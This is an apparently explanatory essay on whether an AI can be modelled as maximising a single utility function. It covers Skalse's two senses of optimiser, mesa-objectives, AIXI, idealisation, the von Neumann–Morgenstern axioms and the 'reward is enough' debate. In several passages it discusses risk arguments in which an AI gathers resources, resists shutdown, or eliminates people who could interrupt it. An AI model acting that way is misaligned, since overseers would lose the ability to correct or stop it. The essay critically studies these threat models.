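# Modelling an AI as the optimiser of a single function: uses, errors and costs in AI risk analysis

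## What does it mean to say that an AI optimises a function?

Much of the research on risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models a future AI system as an agent with one goal, expressed as a mathematical function that scores every possible outcome. In this single-objective model, the agent does whatever it expects to score highest. Writers on AI risk have used the model to argue that a very capable system would gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. Critics reply that people who use the model mistake a way of describing behaviour for something that exists inside the machine. They add that real systems have many aims, or shifting ones, or aims too vague to write down as a function. The disagreement is partly about how the machines work and partly about what the terms mean, so the terms need to be defined first.

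### The basic terms

An objective function is a rule that gives each option or outcome a number, so that a person or a program can rank them. A route planner, for example, might score each route by its travel time in minutes, with lower scores being better. A utility function is an objective function that represents an agent's preferences over outcomes. If a commuter most likes to arrive dry and on time, tolerates arriving dry but late, and hates arriving wet even when she is on time, a utility function for her could give those outcomes 10, 6 and 3.

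An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted utility. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*x* | *a*) · u(*x*)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *x*, P(*x* | *a*) is the probability of *x* if the agent does *a*, and u(*x*) is the utility of *x*. Suppose the commuter can cycle, which gets her in on time but wet if it rains, or take a bus that is always dry and always late. With a 30% chance of rain, cycling is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9 and the bus is worth 6, so a maximiser cycles. At a 60% chance of rain, cycling falls to 5.8 and a maximiser takes the bus.

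Two more terms, reward and policy, come from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program acts and receives scores, and an algorithm adjusts the program's parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more common. Reward is the score, such as 1 point each time the program gets out of a maze and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule, learned or written by hand, by which a system chooses an action in each situation. "If there is a wall ahead, turn left" is a very small policy. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write a policy as π(*a* | *s*), the probability that the system takes action *a* in situation *s*. They had a language model cross a grid of squares and estimated its policy by counting how often it made each move.

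The wall rule contains no scores. Every system that acts has a policy, since it does something in each situation, but it may not have an objective.

### Two senses of "optimiser"

Joar Skalse's *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019) distinguishes two quite different meanings of the word. An optimiser can be a program that searches for a high-scoring answer to a well-defined problem, as a route planner does. It can also be a system that steers its surroundings towards some outcome, as people do when they build a house or run a business.

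A system can run an optimisation algorithm without pushing its environment in a consistent direction, and the reverse is also possible. Skalse imagines connecting a solver for linear programs (a standard class of mathematical optimisation problem) to a simulated environment, so that its answers become actions. Unless someone makes the connection in a particularly clever way, there is no reason to expect those actions to push the environment in any particular direction. A simple reinforcement-learning agent that keeps a table of situations and actions does come to push its environment in a consistent direction, but on Skalse's account it runs no optimisation algorithm.

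Skalse worries that arguments about AI risk can begin with a search program and end with a steering system. His example comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses "tool AI", software meant to work as an instrument with no projects of its own. Bostrom reasons that if software searches for a solution using sophisticated enough methods, it may plan the search itself, including which areas to explore, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. A plan that does well by the software's internal criterion might then begin with acquiring more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt it. Skalse grants that powerful software might manage its own search very well, but he finds no argument for the step from there to acquiring computers or eliminating people.

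A better route planner finds shorter routes faster. Closing roads to other drivers would also shorten the journey, but the planner does not score road closures as options and has no way to carry them out.

Readers of Skalse's post proposed ways to fill the gap. One agreed that a search program will not generally turn itself into a steering system, but noted that training can change it from outside, so a system may only search early in training and become an agent later. Another suggested, without much confidence, that a program that learns to predict missing pieces of a fixed data set might come to know enough about the world to infer that its own operations could affect the data it receives. It might then start choosing predictions for their effects. A third rejected the distinction, arguing that every program runs on a physical computer and so always acts on some part of the world. Skalse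 replies that a computer that solves linear programs very fast is doing something different from one that solves them and also tries to stop people from turning it off, even if the fast one is the better solver.

That answer seems right, but it only addresses the denial. The replies about training and prediction differ because each describes a way that searching could lead to steering. Instead of treating the two as the same, each reply relies on an extra premise, which may be true or false.

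Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system without reference to what goes on inside the optimiser. It is a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set of starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. A marble in a bowl fits the definition because it settles at the bottom wherever someone drops it, even if it is nudged. A Go board with DeepMind's program AlphaGo playing against an opponent also fits, with a far wider range of starting points and disturbances. Optimisation in this sense comes in degrees and does not require a stored function.

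### Three readings of "this AI maximises U"

The claim that a trained system maximises some function U could be about how engineers trained the system, the mechanism inside it, or how its behaviour looks from outside. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk, Skalse and others, 2019) has a name for the function in each case.

The training claim is that the learning procedure selected this system for scoring well on U, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective. This tells us very little about what the system is doing now. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, whose designer chose its shape because it keeps water in, although the cap does not search for anything. Similarly, *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that an agent may not adopt its reward function as its own goal.

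The mechanism claim is much stronger. It is that the system searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on U, and that U is explicitly represented somewhere inside the system. U is then called the mesa-objective ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta").

The as-if claim is that the system behaves as a maximiser of U would, whatever mechanism produces its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues call such a U the behavioural objective, which is roughly the function that a perfect observer would infer from everything the system does.

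Their toy example shows how the three claims differ. Engineers reward an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. The training claim is settled, because the engineers chose "reach a door" as U. The agent's behaviour in training fits "reach a door" and "reach something red" equally well, so the as-if claim holds for both. If the agent does search by an internal function, it could be using either one. Telling them apart would require a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

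Evidence for the mechanism claim has to come at least partly from inside the model. In the grid experiment, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small programs that read information off a model's internal activity, and recovered plans several moves long and a coarse map showing the model's own position and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with what the probes found. Behaviour alone could not have established this much, though a map that includes the goal is still some way short of a function that scores plans. On grids with a key that opened nothing, the model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. "Maximises its chance of reaching the goal" is a good as-if description of this behaviour, but it doesn't account for the moves towards the key.

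As-if claims have the opposite weakness, in that they are too easy to make. As Hubinger and colleagues observe, even a brick maximises the function that gives 1 to whatever the brick does and 0 to everything else. This description is true but uninformative. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* therefore rejects the idea that the worrying kind of goal-directed behaviour is just any behaviour that can be modelled as maximising expected utility.

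One remedy is to judge the description by how well it predicts. MacDermott and colleagues propose that a system is goal-directed towards U to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising U" predicts its choices well. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores high, and one that wanders at random scores lowest. But the same path fits a mouse that wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, so the path does not show which U the mouse is optimising. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine the proposal in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* and conclude that such a score measures only the fit between a formal model and a system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) likewise holds that there are in general many ways to interpret one system as an agent.

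Not everyone accepts that as-if descriptions are only a way of speaking. The "intentional stance" of that title is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for treating a system as though it had beliefs and desires because this helps to predict it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, if Dennett's criterion is right, the usefulness of describing an AI system as an agent is good evidence that it really is one. Someone who accepts this will see a less sharp line between description and reality than Rajcic and Søgaard do, although a system that is an agent need not contain a stored U.

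Economists and philosophers have long had the same argument about people. In Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 theory, read as psychology, a person works out the utility of each outcome, multiplies it by its probability, adds up the results and chooses the option with the largest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 version starts from preferences. If the preferences meet certain conditions, there is a function that reproduces them, but it plays no part in producing the choice. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, says that philosophers typically regard utilities as psychologically real, while economists regard them as mere representations of preference. He prefers the philosophers' interpretation for describing behaviour but thinks the economists' is indispensable for working out what people ought to choose. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation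 of decision theory*, defends a behavioural interpretation of preference even for those who want to explain choices in everyday psychological terms.

### The charge of a category mistake

The phrase "category mistake" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In his best-known example, from *Descartes' myth* (Ryle, 1949), a visitor to Oxford or Cambridge sees the colleges, libraries, museums and offices, and then asks where the university is. He expects one more building, but the university is the way everything he has already seen fits together.

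Another of Ryle's examples is closer to the case of AI. John Doe can be a friend or an enemy of Richard Roe, but not of the Average Taxpayer. Statements about the Average Taxpayer can still be true, because they summarise facts about real people. Ryle remarks that if Doe thinks of the Average Taxpayer as a fellow citizen, he will come to think of him as a kind of ghost. A utility function fitted to a system's behaviour is a summary in the same way, and the alleged mistake is to treat it as a part of the machine that controls the other parts.

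How serious this error is depends on what a category mistake is, and philosophers have not agreed on that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* contrasts "The number two is blue", which is odd in a distinctive way, with "2 + 2 = 5", which is just false. It does not define the term, and it reports a long dispute over whether sentences like the first are meaningless or simply false.

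The contrast is still useful, because much of what people say about AI systems and functions is at worst false, rather than a category mistake. The mechanism claim makes sense. If researchers look inside a system and find neither a search nor a stored U, the claim is false, just as it is false to say that a college has a chapel when it has none. As-if claims can be false too. If the commuter believes that there is a 60% chance of rain and cycles anyway, she is not behaving like a maximiser with utilities of 10, 6 and 3. The category mistake occurs only when someone establishes an as-if claim and then reasons as though the function were a component of the system, with effects of its own.

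The single-objective model makes several claims about a system, and a critic can reject any one of them without rejecting the others. One claim is that the system has a single function. A household robot might instead have one routine for tidying and another for keeping out of people's way, with nothing that trades the two off. Another claim is that the function never changes. A route planner that minimises travel time today and tolls tomorrow has a single, real objective each day, but not a fixed one. Dropping this second claim creates a problem, raised in a forum exchange under *Why do we assume that any AGI can meaningfully be described as a utility maximizer?* One participant holds that humans constantly optimise a reward function that changes from moment to moment. Another replies that the function can then be whatever explains the behaviour, and the theory becomes a tautology.

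Another claim is that the system *pursues* the function rather than merely fitting it. The bottle cap fits one unchanging function perfectly but pursues nothing. The claim about pursuit is the only part of the charge to which Ryle's diagnosis clearly applies. The complaints about how many functions there are and whether they change are factual, and a defender can answer them by admitting that the model is a deliberate simplification and arguing that it is a good one. A commenter on *Agency is not a natural kind* doubts that it is. He calls the picture of an agent as a blank slate with a utility function "a drastic over-idealization", and thinks that an agent is naturally a loose hierarchical bundle of evolved or learned rules of thumb.

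## Why do researchers model an AI as having a single objective?

The single-objective model is useful mainly because it makes an AI's behaviour easier to analyse mathematically. Once an analyst assumes that an AI has one fixed utility function, questions about what it will do have definite answers, and she can often calculate them or prove something about them.

### What one number buys

Suppose a warehouse robot can work fast, moving 50 parcels an hour and breaking 2, or carefully, moving 40 and breaking none. If it has separate scores for parcels and breakages, each option is better on one score, and the analyst can't tell which the robot will choose. A single utility function combines the scores, so the analyst can predict the choice. If each parcel adds 1 and each breakage subtracts 10, working fast scores 30 and working carefully scores 40, so a robot that maximises the function works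 carefully. If each breakage subtracts only 3, it works fast, because that scores 44 against 40. The analyst can also calculate that the choice changes at a penalty of 5 per breakage. In most risk arguments, the analyst assumes such a function rather than deriving it from preferences, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

A single objective also makes planning easier. Suppose the robot can spend the morning recharging, which earns nothing, or working, which earns 2 points but leaves the battery low. In the afternoon it can try a long route worth 10 points or take a short, safe one worth 5. The long route succeeds 80% of the time on a full battery and 20% of the time on a low one. The analyst works backwards from the afternoon. With a full battery, the long route is better because it is worth 8 points on average. With a low battery it is worth only 2, so the short route is better. Recharging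 therefore totals 0 + 8 = 8 points and working totals 2 + 5 = 7, so a maximiser recharges.

The general rule is

V(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · [*r* + V(*s′*)]

where V(*s*) is the most the agent can expect to collect from situation *s* onwards, *r* is the immediate reward and *s′* is the situation that comes next. This is a Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, and *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) places such equations at the heart of the theory of sequential decisions. They can save an enormous amount of work. Over 30 shifts with two actions in each, there are more than a billion sequences of actions. If all that matters at the start of a shift is whether the battery is full or low, working backwards takes 120 evaluations.

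The method depends on the same function scoring both the morning and the afternoon. If at midday the robot came to dislike long routes, it would take the short route even with a full battery. Recharging in the morning would then lead to 5 points instead of 8, and working would have been the better choice. To predict even the first move, the analyst would need a theory of how the robot's aims change.

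A fixed function also makes general proofs possible. A theorem about maximisers can leave the utility function unspecified, so it can cover a whole class of agents, including ones nobody has built. The theorems on proxies and power used in risk arguments have this form.

### AIXI

AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, takes this approach about as far as it can go. Hutter set out an early version in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), a fuller account, begins with the claim that most, if not all, known facets of intelligence "can be formulated as goal-driven". Hutter concludes that it is enough to study goal-driven AI. That is a reasonable way to choose a definition, but for systems that are creative or good with language, it is only a claim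 that they can be described as if they were pursuing a goal.

In each cycle of Hutter's set-up, the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's utility is its total reward over a lifetime of *m* cycles. Hutter keeps *m* finite because the total may otherwise grow without limit. An agent that earned 1 point per cycle for ever and one that earned 2 would both have an infinite total, so their totals would not show which did better.

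Hutter then builds the model in stages, first supposing that the agent knows exactly how its environment works. In that case, the best policy is the one with the highest total reward, and if there are finitely many possible behaviours, the agent can find it by checking them all. He remarks that the unrealistic assumption of full knowledge has "trivialized everything". He next supposes that the agent knows only the probabilities of different environments, so it maximises expected total reward.

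In AIXI itself the agent does not know those probabilities either. The model assumes only that the environment's behaviour follows some probability distribution that a computer could in principle calculate. To fill the gap, Hutter uses a method from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Every program that could have produced what the agent has seen so far counts as a hypothesis about the environment, and shorter programs get more weight. AIXI's policy is

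*p*\* = argmax over *p* of Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) · V(*p*, *q*)

where the sum runs over those programs *q*, ℓ(*q*) is the length of *q* in bits, and V(*p*, *q*) is the future reward that policy *p* would collect if *q* were the true environment. "Argmax" means the policy for which the sum is largest. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simple explanations dominate until the evidence rules them out. The formula is the expected-utility formula again, with these weights in place of the probabilities.

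Hutter claims that there are strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. According to *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), "partial proofs" support those arguments. *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) describes one example of the kind of theorem that the model allows. If a single policy would, in every environment in a class, eventually earn as much per cycle, on average, as an agent that had known its environment from the start, then an agent that maximises expected reward over a suitable weighted mixture of those environments will eventually earn as much too. The proof requires no other information about the environments.

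The condition on the class excludes many cases. If an agent must choose between two unmarked doors, one leading to permanent reward and the other to none, no policy can guarantee doing as well as an agent that knew which was which. Decisions with irreversible consequences, which matter most in discussions of catastrophic risk, can easily fall outside the theorem.

Nobody can build AIXI as specified, because no program can compute its choices. Computing them would mean weighing every possible program, including those that run for ever without producing an answer, and no general procedure can identify all of those. Hutter defines a limited version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to length *l* and running time *t*. Its computing time is of the order of *t* · 2^*l*. For programs of 300 bits, about as much information as 38 typed characters, 2^*l* is about 2 × 10^90, more than the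 usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The shortcut that helped with the warehouse robot does not help with AIXI, because AIXI treats the whole history so far as the current situation, so the same situation never comes up twice.

Workable approximations exist. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) reports promising results from a program called MC-AIXI-CTW. It replaces the sum over all programs with a prediction method that needs much less computation, and it samples possible futures instead of examining every one.

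Less obviously, Hutter also departs from reality by keeping the agent and the environment separate. Each has its own working memory, which the other cannot access. A real AI runs on computers that are part of the world it acts on, and people can switch those computers off or retrain the system. The question of whether an AI would resist shutdown is partly about this connection, so researchers cannot answer it using AIXI alone.

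### Other reasons for using the model

Some researchers value an ideal agent as a limiting case. The 2007 history recommends AIXI as a yardstick for feasible systems and says that it identifies the limits of both human and artificial intelligence. A limit is most informative about systems that are approaching it. The forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* distinguishes the hypothesis that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as broadly capable as a person, will behave as if it maximises some utility function from the hypothesis that systems will come closer to doing so as they improve well beyond human level. Someone could accept the second and reject the first. The post suggests that, in that case, researchers might have many years to work on AIs that, like people, are only partly goal-directed.

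Safety researchers also treat the maximiser as a worst case, hoping that a precaution strong enough for a perfect planner will be strong enough for anything weaker. This is sensible when the danger is a system that looks for ways around the precaution. But an AI that acts erratically may cause damage that no competent maximiser would have reason to cause, and a precaution designed for the maximiser may not prevent it.

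Modelling an AI as having a single objective also lets researchers predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. A weak chess player cannot predict a strong program's next move, or he would play as well as the program, but he can be very confident that he will lose. He only needs to know that the program's objective is to win and that it plays well. For an AI with capabilities that nobody understands in detail, this may be the only kind of prediction available. It is harder to make than in chess, where the rules define winning, because the goal of a general-purpose AI is usually in dispute.

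The model also makes a danger easy to explain. In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips or the means of making them. People with no technical background can see from this that an AI could do great harm without hating anyone, but they may also conclude that the danger depends on somebody giving a machine one silly goal.

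Models that are easy to use tend to stay in use after their faults are well known. In the discussion under *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, one commenter argues that economists adopted utility theory mainly because it was tractable and because they envied physics. He thinks it is a useful first approximation for people, "but only as a starting point". Prospect theory, a rival that describes how people actually weigh gains and losses, does better in experiments, but he says that its mathematics is hard and that economists have therefore mostly not rebuilt their larger theories on it. He is replying to a participant who defends utility theory as an account of what people could coherently value on reflection, and who sees no comparable argument for prospect theory. That defence seems fair if utility theory is used as a standard for choices, but it doesn't help much with predicting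 what a particular machine will do.

### When is a false assumption acceptable?

Economists had a version of this dispute long before AI researchers did. Their theory described firms as maximising profit, and critics objected that managers do not work through the theory's calculations. The economist Milton Friedman replied in 1953 that an assumption should be judged by whether it is a good enough approximation for the purpose at hand, and that the only way to find out is to see whether the theory predicts well.

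Friedman compared the case to a falling ball. A compact ball dropped from a roof lands at almost exactly the time given by the formula for a vacuum, despite the air, but a feather does not. Measuring the air pressure alone would not show which objects the formula suits. Similarly, an expert billiard player shoots as if he had calculated the angles, and firms behave as if they maximised profit because those that stray too far from it tend to go out of business.

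A defender of the single-objective model can make a similar argument, with training in place of the market. By Friedman's own standard, though, there is much less reason to trust the model in AI risk than there was to trust profit maximisation in economics. His confidence in profit maximisation came largely from a long record of predictions that had survived testing, while the most serious claims about AI risk concern systems that do not exist yet. Friedman also warned that success for one purpose does not establish success for another. An assumption that predicts how firms set prices may be no use for deciding whether they conspired to fix them. Similarly, the maximiser model works for a chess program, but that is only slight evidence about whether an AI assistant would resist being switched off.

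Putting a deliberate falsehood in a model is called idealisation, which *Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) defines as the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories. Weisberg notes that philosophers had not agreed on how to justify it, and he distinguishes three kinds by what the scientist is trying to achieve.

In Galilean idealisation, a scientist distorts a problem to make it tractable and expects to remove the distortion later. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* attributes to the philosopher Ernan McMullin the view that such distortions are harmless as long as scientists can, at least in principle, replace them as science progresses. Much of Hutter's work fits this pattern. He drops the assumption that the agent knows its environment, and with AIXI*tl* he drops the assumption of unlimited computing power. But he never drops the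 assumption that the agent maximises one total reward, so his progress on the others gives no reason to think that this one can be removed.

Minimalist idealisation keeps only the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon. A researcher uses the single-objective model in this way if they think that planning skill plus almost any goal is enough to produce an AI that gathers resources, and they do not intend to add the missing detail later. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, disputes the common defence that the false parts of idealised models distort only what is irrelevant. He doubts that scientists can generally separate a model's accurate parts from its inaccurate ones. The warehouse robot shows why this could be a problem here. "The robot plans ahead" may be accurate and "it has one fixed function" inaccurate, but every step of the calculation used the function, so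 removing it would leave no prediction.

Multiple-models idealisation means keeping several incompatible models, each useful for something different. A researcher might model an AI as pursuing a single objective when studying its long-range plans, and as a loose bundle of learned habits when studying its everyday behaviour. This approach is modest and quite attractive, but she still has to decide which model to trust when their predictions conflict, as they may well do about shutdown.

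Not everyone thinks a scientist must be able to undo an idealisation to justify it. Luo and Chua (2026) argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that philosophers' standard account of removing idealisations is itself too idealised, and they don't require the improved model to come as close to a realistic one. They still look for some procedure that shows how a model can support inferences about the world. Researchers who use the single-objective model would have to supply such a procedure for each conclusion they draw from it.

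### Three ways to assume one fixed utility function

Weisberg's kinds concern a scientist's purpose. Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, is more useful for seeing what an assumption commits someone to. He rejects Friedman's dictum "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions", saying that Friedman failed to distinguish three types of assumption and that the dictum is false of all three. A negligibility assumption states that some factor has a negligible effect on the phenomenon under study. A domain assumption states where the theory applies. A heuristic assumption simplifies the development of the theory. The sentence "the AI has one fixed utility function" can be any of these, and each needs different support.

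As a negligibility assumption, the single objective means that the AI has other aims, or that its aims change, but that this makes almost no difference to the behaviour in question. The assumption is acceptable if including the neglected aims would barely change the prediction, so it can be acceptable for one prediction about a system and not for another. In the grid experiment by Arghal and colleagues, the language model's attraction to a useless key hardly affected whether it reached the goal, but it accounted for most of the model's wasted moves. An AI's tendency to obey a stop command might likewise have no visible effect during years of ordinary work, but determine what happens when somebody gives the command. Treating that tendency as negligible when predicting how the AI will respond to shutdown therefore assumes the answer.

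If we read the sentence as a domain assumption, it restricts the theory to AIs that have one fixed utility function. The theory's conclusions can then be correct about those systems and imply nothing about others. To use them as a forecast, a researcher needs evidence that some actual or likely system falls within the domain, and a way to tell which systems do. A chess program that searches for moves with a fixed scoring rule clearly falls within it. Fitting a function to a trained language model's past behaviour would not show that the model belongs there, because some function always fits. A researcher could also define the domain as "sufficiently capable systems", but would then need to argue that greater capability makes a system more like a maximiser.

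Researchers who use a single objective as a heuristic make the weakest claim, that one fixed function is a convenient starting point, much as a physics student first solves a problem without friction. This is acceptable only if someone can then allow several aims, or changing ones, and check whether the conclusion still holds. Until someone does, the result shows how an argument might go, and it is too early to assign it a probability or base a policy on it.

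Musgrave conjectures that an assumption can change type under criticism without anyone noticing. A negligibility assumption may become a domain assumption, and then a mere heuristic. For example, a researcher might predict that advanced AIs will resist shutdown because any aims besides their main one will make no practical difference. When a critic points to systems with conflicting aims, the researcher answers that the theory was only ever about true maximisers. When the critic asks whether anyone is going to build one, the researcher answers that the model was just a starting point. Each answer may be reasonable, but the first narrows the prediction to true maximisers and the second reduces it to a suggestion for further work. The researcher should lower her confidence in the original prediction each time.

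## Can several aims always be written as one function?

Several aims can often be combined into one function, so showing that a system has several aims does not refute the single-objective model. Combining objectives into one number is called scalarisation. The warehouse robot's score, which added 1 point per parcel and subtracted 10 per breakage, was a simple example. It was a weighted sum, and some well-known objections to single objectives apply only to weighted sums.

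### Weighted sums and their limits

Suppose a council has three plans for a street and scores each out of 10 for safety and for traffic flow. Plan A scores (10, 0), plan B scores (4, 4) and plan C scores (0, 10). If safety has a weight of *w* and traffic flow a weight of 1 − *w*, A totals 10*w*, C totals 10(1 − *w*), and B totals 4 whatever *w* is. The totals for A and C add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and B never has the highest total. A council that prefers B as a compromise can't get it by adjusting the weights.

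A function that scores each plan by the lower of its two numbers would select B, because A and C get 0 and B gets 4. This is still a single function, so having two aims, and even insisting on a balance between them, does not by itself rule out a single objective.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) describe the general problem with weighted sums in *Scalar reward is not enough*. An option is on the Pareto front if no other option does better on one aim without doing worse on the other. Where the front bends inwards, as it does at B, no choice of weights gives the options there the highest total.

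The problem is harder when options involve chance. Suppose the council considers tossing a coin between A and C. Whichever plan wins, its lower score is 0, so the toss has an expected utility of 0 and B is still best. If the council instead averages the scores first, which gives (5, 5), and then takes the lower number, the toss gets 5 and beats B. This second method gives every option a number, including gambles, but it does not maximise the expected value of any utility function.

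### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem explains why. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options that give various outcomes with known probabilities. An outcome that is certain counts as a lottery too. The theorem has four axioms, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate with an apple, a banana and some chocolate:

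- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third does not change which the agent prefers. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer "heads an apple, tails chocolate" to "heads a banana, tails chocolate", however biased the coin.
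- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, there is some probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if, for some utility function *u*, the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected *u*.

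The utility numbers come from continuity. The commuter's utility of 6 for arriving dry but late means she is indifferent between the bus and a gamble with a 3/7 chance of her best outcome, worth 10, and a 4/7 chance of her worst, worth 3, since 3/7 × 10 + 4/7 × 3 = 6. The scale is arbitrary. Doubling every utility and adding 1 gives 21, 13 and 7 but doesn't change her choices.

The council that averages first violates independence. It is indifferent between A and C, because each scores 0. Independence then requires it to be indifferent between C for certain and a coin toss between A and C, but it prefers the toss, which it scores 5. This preference is not obviously irrational. A parent with one treat and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright.

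### Preferences that no function represents

Completeness can fail as well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person choosing between staying in a democratic country, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and yet not think them equally good. Improving one option slightly can distinguish this from indifference. If she thought the two exactly equal, an extra £100 for moving would make her prefer to move, so if she is just as torn as before, she did not think them equal.

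A single function cannot represent her preferences. If it scores one country higher, it implies that she prefers that country, which she does not. If it scores them equally, moving with an extra £100 must score higher than staying, and she has no such preference. Two functions, one for freedom and one for security, can represent her preferences better, with a rule that she prefers an option only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. Bowling and colleagues note that Robert Aumann published a utility theory that does not assume completeness in 1962. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite empirical work finding that people's preferences are incomplete. Whether others could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences is disputed.

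Even when preferences are complete, a single function may also be unable to represent them if they give one continuous quantity strict priority over another. Suppose a driver rates journeys for safety and speed, each on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. She always prefers the safer journey and considers speed only to break exact ties. Assume that some function *u* represents her ranking. At each safety level *x*, the fastest journey scores higher than the slowest, so there is an interval between *u*(*x*, 0) and *u*(*x*, 1). Any gain in safety outweighs any gain in speed, so the intervals for different safety levels never overlap. Each interval contains at least one fraction, so every safety level would have a fraction of its own. But Georg Cantor proved that there are more points on a continuous line than there are fractions, so no such *u* exists.

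This matters less on a real computer than it seems to. If safety comes in whole-number grades, the function "twice the grade plus the speed" ranks all journeys correctly, and any machine that stores numbers with limited precision has only finitely many grades. The function still ranks gambles incorrectly. A driver who gives safety strict priority would accept the slowest journey for a one-in-a-billion chance of a higher grade, but a driver who maximises the function would not. Strict priority violates the continuity axiom. Bowling and colleagues credit Melvin Hausner with a 1953 version of the theorem that drops this axiom and uses utilities with several dimensions.

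### A function that fits anything

There is also the opposite problem. Some function fits every possible system, as one fits the brick in Hubinger and colleagues' example. For any policy that always does the same thing after the same history, define

*u*(*h*) = 1 if every action in history *h* is the one the policy would take, and 0 otherwise.

Any policy maximises expected utility under a function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, because the policy always scores 1 and nothing can score more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples more than oranges, but her purchases fit just as well with a function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases.

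Every policy can have a utility function even though some preferences have none. The proofs about preferences concern a fixed set of outcomes, such as the two countries, whereas the trivial function scores whole histories, including the agent's own actions. The person torn between the two countries will end up in one of them, even if only by putting off the decision, and the trivial function will fit whatever she does but won't show that she was torn.

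The claim that a system maximises something therefore predicts nothing until we restrict the permitted functions. Suppose someone claims that the warehouse robot maximises a function of parcels and breakages alone, which rises with parcels and falls with breakages. That claim would be false if the robot moved 40 parcels and broke 2 when it knew that it could move 50 and break 2. All the predictive content comes from the restriction, so the restriction needs evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise say that strong results about maximisers typically need extra assumptions about which utility functions are possible. They suggest that limits on computation could supply one such restriction, because there are many functions that a mathematician can write down but no practical program can coherently maximise.

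### Is a single reward enough?

In reinforcement learning the question is narrower, because the agent maximises the total of rewards that arrive step by step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of one numerical signal. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, proposes a different hypothesis, that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising reward in a rich environment. For example, a squirrel that only minimises its hunger needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find the ones it has buried, and some social skill to stop other squirrels from stealing them.

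Silver and colleagues accept that a designer can in principle produce any behaviour by choosing a reward tailored to it. Such a reward is close to the trivial function. They intend their own hypothesis to be much stronger, because it implies that one simple reward should produce many abilities that nobody rewarded separately. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go from a reward of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for every earlier move.

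Vamplew and colleagues replied that reward should be a vector, with a separate number for each objective. Their arguments vary in strength. The one about weighted sums does not apply to non-linear functions. They also argue that no single signal could combine an animal's pain and hunger, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. That seems too strong, because a function that takes current pain and hunger as inputs can put pain first and give hunger more weight as it grows.

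The argument about learning is more convincing. Suppose the warehouse robot has seen only its combined scores, and the manager then cuts the penalty per breakage. The robot has to try both methods again to learn which is now better. If it had recorded parcels and breakages separately, it could work out the new scores immediately. This is a good reason to build agents that track each aim separately, even if their choices at any one time fit a single function.

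Glukhov (2022) also criticises Silver and colleagues in *Reward is not enough*, using their example of a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. Such a robot might get rid of utensils, pets and children, since they all make a mess. Glukhov accepts that a designer could write constraints into the reward, but the designer would have to know in advance which ones were needed. This is an objection to relying on people to choose the right function, and a right function could still exist.

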